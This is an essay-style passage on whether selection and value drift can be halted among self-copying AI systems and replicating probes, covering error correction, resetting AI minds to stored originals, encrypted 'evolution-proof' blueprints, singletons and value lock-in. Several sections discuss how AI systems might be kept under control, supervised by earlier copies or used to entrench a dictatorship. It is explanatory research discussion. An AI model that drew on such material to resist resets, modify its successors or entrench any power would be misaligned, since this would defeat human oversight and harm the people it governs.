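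Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could use error correction to preserve complex goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They point out that engineers already have error-correcting codes that need much less storage than extra copies, and that voting can protect calculations as well as files. These methods rely on errors occurring independently. An earthquake can damage every bit in a data centre at once, so the copies would have to be spread across many places, where only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

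Exact copying prevents random mutation, but selection can still act on variants that already exist. Suppose one program in a million leaves 1 per cent more copies per generation than the rest. If copying is perfect, its descendants will make up half the population after about 1,390 generations, or less than four years if a generation lasts a day. Copying errors would slow this down by changing some of the descendants. Unless all the programs are alike at the start, selection continues under exact copying until one variant has replaced the others. Bostrom makes a similar objection to any plan that relies on preventing dangerous variants. Some people alive today would probably make many copies of themselves if they could, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

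### Keeping the same goals while learning

Two exact copies of an AI system stop being identical once they begin to learn. If one works in a hospital and the other in a bank, they will have different memories by the evening. If later copies inherit those memories, the population has heritable variation again, even without copying errors.

Error correction ensures that computers store data and run programs correctly, but Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that a program that runs correctly may still change its goals because of something it has learned. Error correction could protect goals kept in a separate file, but human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and the same may be true of AI.

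They propose repeatedly returning to a stored original. An institution could store an AI mind that understands the institution's founding goals, and start a copy whenever a difficult case arose. The copy would learn only what it needed to judge that case. The institution could also start several copies and give each the evidence in a different order, to check whether the way they were briefed had influenced the verdict. Systems that do routine work would frequently return to a tested version. Systems that do research need longer experience, so copies that had learned less would supervise them and approve each new design.

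These precautions would be a handicap under competition. A system that returns to its original state every night loses what it learned during the day, and a rival that retains what it learns will soon do the job better. Finnveden and colleagues can accept this handicap because they assume the institution already dominates the world's economy and armed forces and can ban unsafe rivals. Their way of limiting variation therefore depends on the institution already controlling which systems multiply.

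They are more confident that an institution could store its goals than that it could prevent drift, though they think it could probably do both. Leaving aside contact with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they consider a probability of at least 20 per cent fairly well supported. These estimates cover whether such stability is feasible, not whether anyone will attempt it.

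Bostrom is less optimistic about preventing new variants. Minds that combine modules, gain new abilities or encounter new ideas can change in ways nobody predicted. Preventing every such change might require a completely static society, which he considers undesirable in itself. He suggests a more modest "safety pact", in which a mind lets agents it trusts reverse the changes it makes to itself. An upload could appoint a copy made before a change, and the copy would reverse the change if it recognised it as bad. The pact would not restrain a rival who hadn't made one.

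### Replicators designed not to evolve

Engineers could also allow copying errors but make them fatal. Bostrom credits the engineer Eric Drexler, who described microscopic self-copying machines in *Engines of Creation*, with the idea of making them "evolution-proof". The machines would encrypt their instructions so that almost any random change would destroy the machine. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, recommended the same precaution in its 2000 guidelines on molecular nanotechnology.

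If a cipher encrypts a machine's whole blueprint as one block, changing a single bit of the encrypted version changes about half the bits of the decoded one. A machine with such a mutation would decode nonsense and build nothing, whereas a mutation in DNA often alters just one building block of one protein, and the organism survives. Variation would still arise in the encrypted blueprints, but no descendants would inherit it. The nanodevices Yudkowsky imagined would be safe from evolution for this reason.

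*To evolve or not to evolve* proposes several such precautions for self-replicating machines that 3D-print their own computers. The machines would use error-correcting codes, would not learn while operating, and could receive messages but not send them to one another. Blocking messages between machines would also stop a useful change in one from spreading to others.

Encryption protects against accidental changes to the blueprint but not deliberate ones. Anyone who has the key can decode the blueprint, edit it and encrypt it again, and the new version may work perfectly. An AI agent that writes its successor's code could do the same. Most variation among AI systems comes from deliberate changes, so encryption would prevent only a small part of it. A careless or hostile designer could also leave the protection out. If machines of both kinds were competing without human control, only the unprotected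 ones could adapt.

### Would copying errors stop a lineage?

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that copying errors would eventually destroy a population of self-replicating machines. This would explain why nobody has found an alien probe in our solar system, although probes that copied themselves at each star could cross the galaxy in a few million years. Every machine works with limited accuracy, he reasons, so a slightly worn or misshapen tool makes slightly worse tools for the next probe, even if the probe's computer preserves the instructions perfectly.

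In his simple model, each generation of probes works 95 per cent as well as the one before, so after n generations their quality is

S = 0.95^n

and the time they need to build the next generation, in years, is

T = 425 / (S − 0.1)

The first generation takes 500 years, the twentieth about 1,640 and the fortieth about 14,900. By the forty-fifth, quality has fallen below a tenth of the original level and copying stops. If stars are five light years apart, the probes never get further than 225 light years from home.

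The collapse follows from the assumption that every generation loses 5 per cent. Living cells face a similar problem, because the ribosomes that build proteins are partly made of proteins. Kowald explains that errors keep growing only if the ribosomes' accuracy is below a certain threshold. Above that threshold, where living cells normally stay, the error rate settles at a stable level.

Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe that stays above the threshold too, but he thinks nobody would have a reason to. A less accurate probe can be smaller and quicker to copy. Even builders who lived for a few thousand years would have little interest in stars that take 40,000 years to reach. This argument hardly applies to the AI institutions that Finnveden and colleagues describe, which would not die of old age and might value distant stars.

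The history of industry also gives reason to doubt that each generation of tools must be less accurate than the last. Nineteenth-century engineers made very flat metal plates by comparing three plates in pairs and scraping away the high spots, with no flat original to copy. A probe that could do something similar would not have to inherit its parent's inaccuracies. It would still have to survive an interstellar journey, and Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, points to the ageing of materials and repair systems over that time.

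Kowald's model also has no selection, because all the probes in a generation are equally good. If some were more accurate by chance and built more accurate offspring, they would finish copying sooner and leave more descendants, so selection would oppose the decline. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) considers a case in which errors gradually enter the probes' programming and some probes begin to produce destructive offspring that go on reproducing. Errors supply a lineage with new variants if some of the altered machines still work, and end it if none do. Encryption would make nearly all errors in the instructions fatal, but it would not affect variation in the tools.

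### One power at the highest level

Selection would also stop if every variant left the same number of descendants. Bostrom suggests a less strict approach, using taxes, subsidies and laws to change which types multiply so that the ones people value can compete. In the economy of rented mental modules that he fears, for example, a tax on outsourcing could keep whole minds competitive while still allowing modules where they were most useful.

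Such a tax could be small. In the earlier example of two groups growing at 2.0 and 1.9 per cent a year, an annual tax of about 0.1 per cent of the faster group's wealth would make them grow equally fast and cancel the selection that comes from their different spending habits. Selection would still act on their other differences, so the authority would be controlling it, much as a breeder does, rather than ending it.

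A single country could not control evolution for long by taxing its most productive members to support others. It would grow more slowly than a country without such a policy, and selection would reappear between countries. Suppose nine of ten equally rich countries adopt the policy, and the tenth grows 0.5 per cent a year faster as a result. The tenth will own half of the world's wealth after about 440 years. Countries that expected this might abandon the policy long before then. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution.

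Besides a world government, the examples of such a power, or singleton, that Bostrom (2006) gives in *What is a singleton?* include a stable alliance of leading states, a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship, and a widely shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. A singleton might allow most experiments and act only against developments that threatened its basic rules. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might not. The complete human control over AI copying that Müller and colleagues recommend would require something like a singleton, at least for that one purpose.

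This definition is so broad that any arrangement regulating reproduction everywhere would count as a singleton, which makes the claim that only a singleton could control evolution nearly true by definition. A clearer alternative is a world in which defence is much easier than attack, which the philosopher William MacAskill discusses in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). If no power could take another's territory, even a slow-growing one could keep its land and customs without anyone's permission. Powers would then compete mainly for unclaimed resources, and selection between them would weaken once they had claimed every star they could reach.

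Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, because attackers developed new weapons. A permanent advantage would have to last until every important technology had been discovered. MacAskill also describes treaties that AI systems could enforce. Two countries would design their military and police systems to obey the treaty, and each would inspect the other's systems to confirm this. Such a treaty could limit competition without merging the two governments, but only if inspectors could reliably tell what an AI system would do.

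### Control at home and at a distance

A singleton would have to prevent challenges from its own population. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a loyal AI system watches every person all the time. In 2022, renting eight chips that together could probably match the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, or roughly seven times world economic output. If computing became 100 times cheaper, it would cost about 7 per cent of that output.

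They suspect that far less surveillance would be enough. A dominant institution would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Their main doubt is about cybersecurity, because an attack on a highly centralised system might cause trouble everywhere at once.

Distance would make control much harder. A government that sent a question to a colony 1,000 light years away would wait 2,000 years for the answer. Bostrom proposes giving colonists a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and requiring them to give the same desire to all their successors. Checks on new colonists would become stricter as technology improved.

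If each new colony had a one-in-a-million chance of defecting, a billion colonies would include about 1,000 defectors. But if the chance started at one in a million and halved each time the number of colonies doubled, the expected number after 30 doublings would be only 0.00003. This assumes colonies fail independently, whereas colonies that share a design might all fail for the same reason. One defector could start a race like that of Hanson's colonists.

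Bostrom suggests that a singleton could postpone settling space until its methods of control were reliable, but this would not give it control over alien civilisations. Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* on Overcoming Bias, expects any power that dominated our civilisation to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Selection could then resume between civilisations, even if it had stopped within ours for most of that time.

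### The risk of preserving tyranny and error

The forces that keep selection going have also brought down bad governments. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Other regimes have changed because a ruler died or soldiers refused to obey. A singleton would have no foreign enemies, and AI could replace the ageing ruler and the soldiers who might disobey. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. He thinks a future dictator would be more likely to create citizens designed to approve of the regime, who would need no surveillance. Bostrom accepts that a singleton could increase the risk of permanent worldwide oppression.

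Well-meaning rulers could also preserve mistakes. A singleton has no rivals to learn from or to take its place, so it would lack a check like bankruptcy, which removes failing firms. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could keep incoherent values indefinitely if it prevented people from studying philosophy that might expose the problem. It could also halt technological progress to avoid questions its founders had not considered. Constantly resetting and testing AI minds could be a serious wrong if those minds can suffer.

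Some things may be worth making permanent, such as basic human rights or a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except those its founders approved of, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. But voting would not protect people's values if a political party could create millions of AI voters who supported it. The party that created the most voters would win, so selection would reappear inside the institution meant to control it.

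### How soon could the future become fixed?

MacAskill argues that choices made this century could affect the future for as long as civilisation lasts. He calls such effects persistently path-dependent if events could easily have gone differently and the difference predictably changes how good the future is. He expects uncertainty about the future's value, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly through causes other than human extinction or AI systems disempowering people.

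He does not think a government would need permanent control from the start. It might secure its position for ten years, use that time to find a way to hold power for another 20, and then for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After 20 such periods, the government would have lasted more than ten million years. However, if it had a 5 per cent chance of losing power in each period, it would have only a 36 per cent chance of lasting that long. To last indefinitely, it would have to keep reducing the risk per period, even though each period would be twice as long as the last.

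MacAskill had made a similar case in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and Hanson objected to that version. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values change greatly. Software can also last indefinitely, but it becomes less useful and harder to maintain. Hanson therefore denies that immortal AI systems would necessarily have stable values, and he doubts that a single power would take over the world. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* also disputes the book's claims that people can shape the values of future societies and that societies tend to be malleable early on and rigid later.

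Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, and noted that no detailed technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later provided one. Its proposals for resetting and supervising AI systems partly answer Hanson's point about changing values. They do not answer Hanson's doubt about a takeover, because the report assumes a dominant institution without trying to show that one is likely.

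MacAskill's book proposes a long period of moral reflection before humanity makes any irreversible choices, along with limits on how far one country can outgrow the others. Hanson's other objection is that any body strong enough to enforce these measures might also be strong enough to make its own values permanent. He accepts that competition could eventually make values converge too, but he guesses that a central power would do so much faster.
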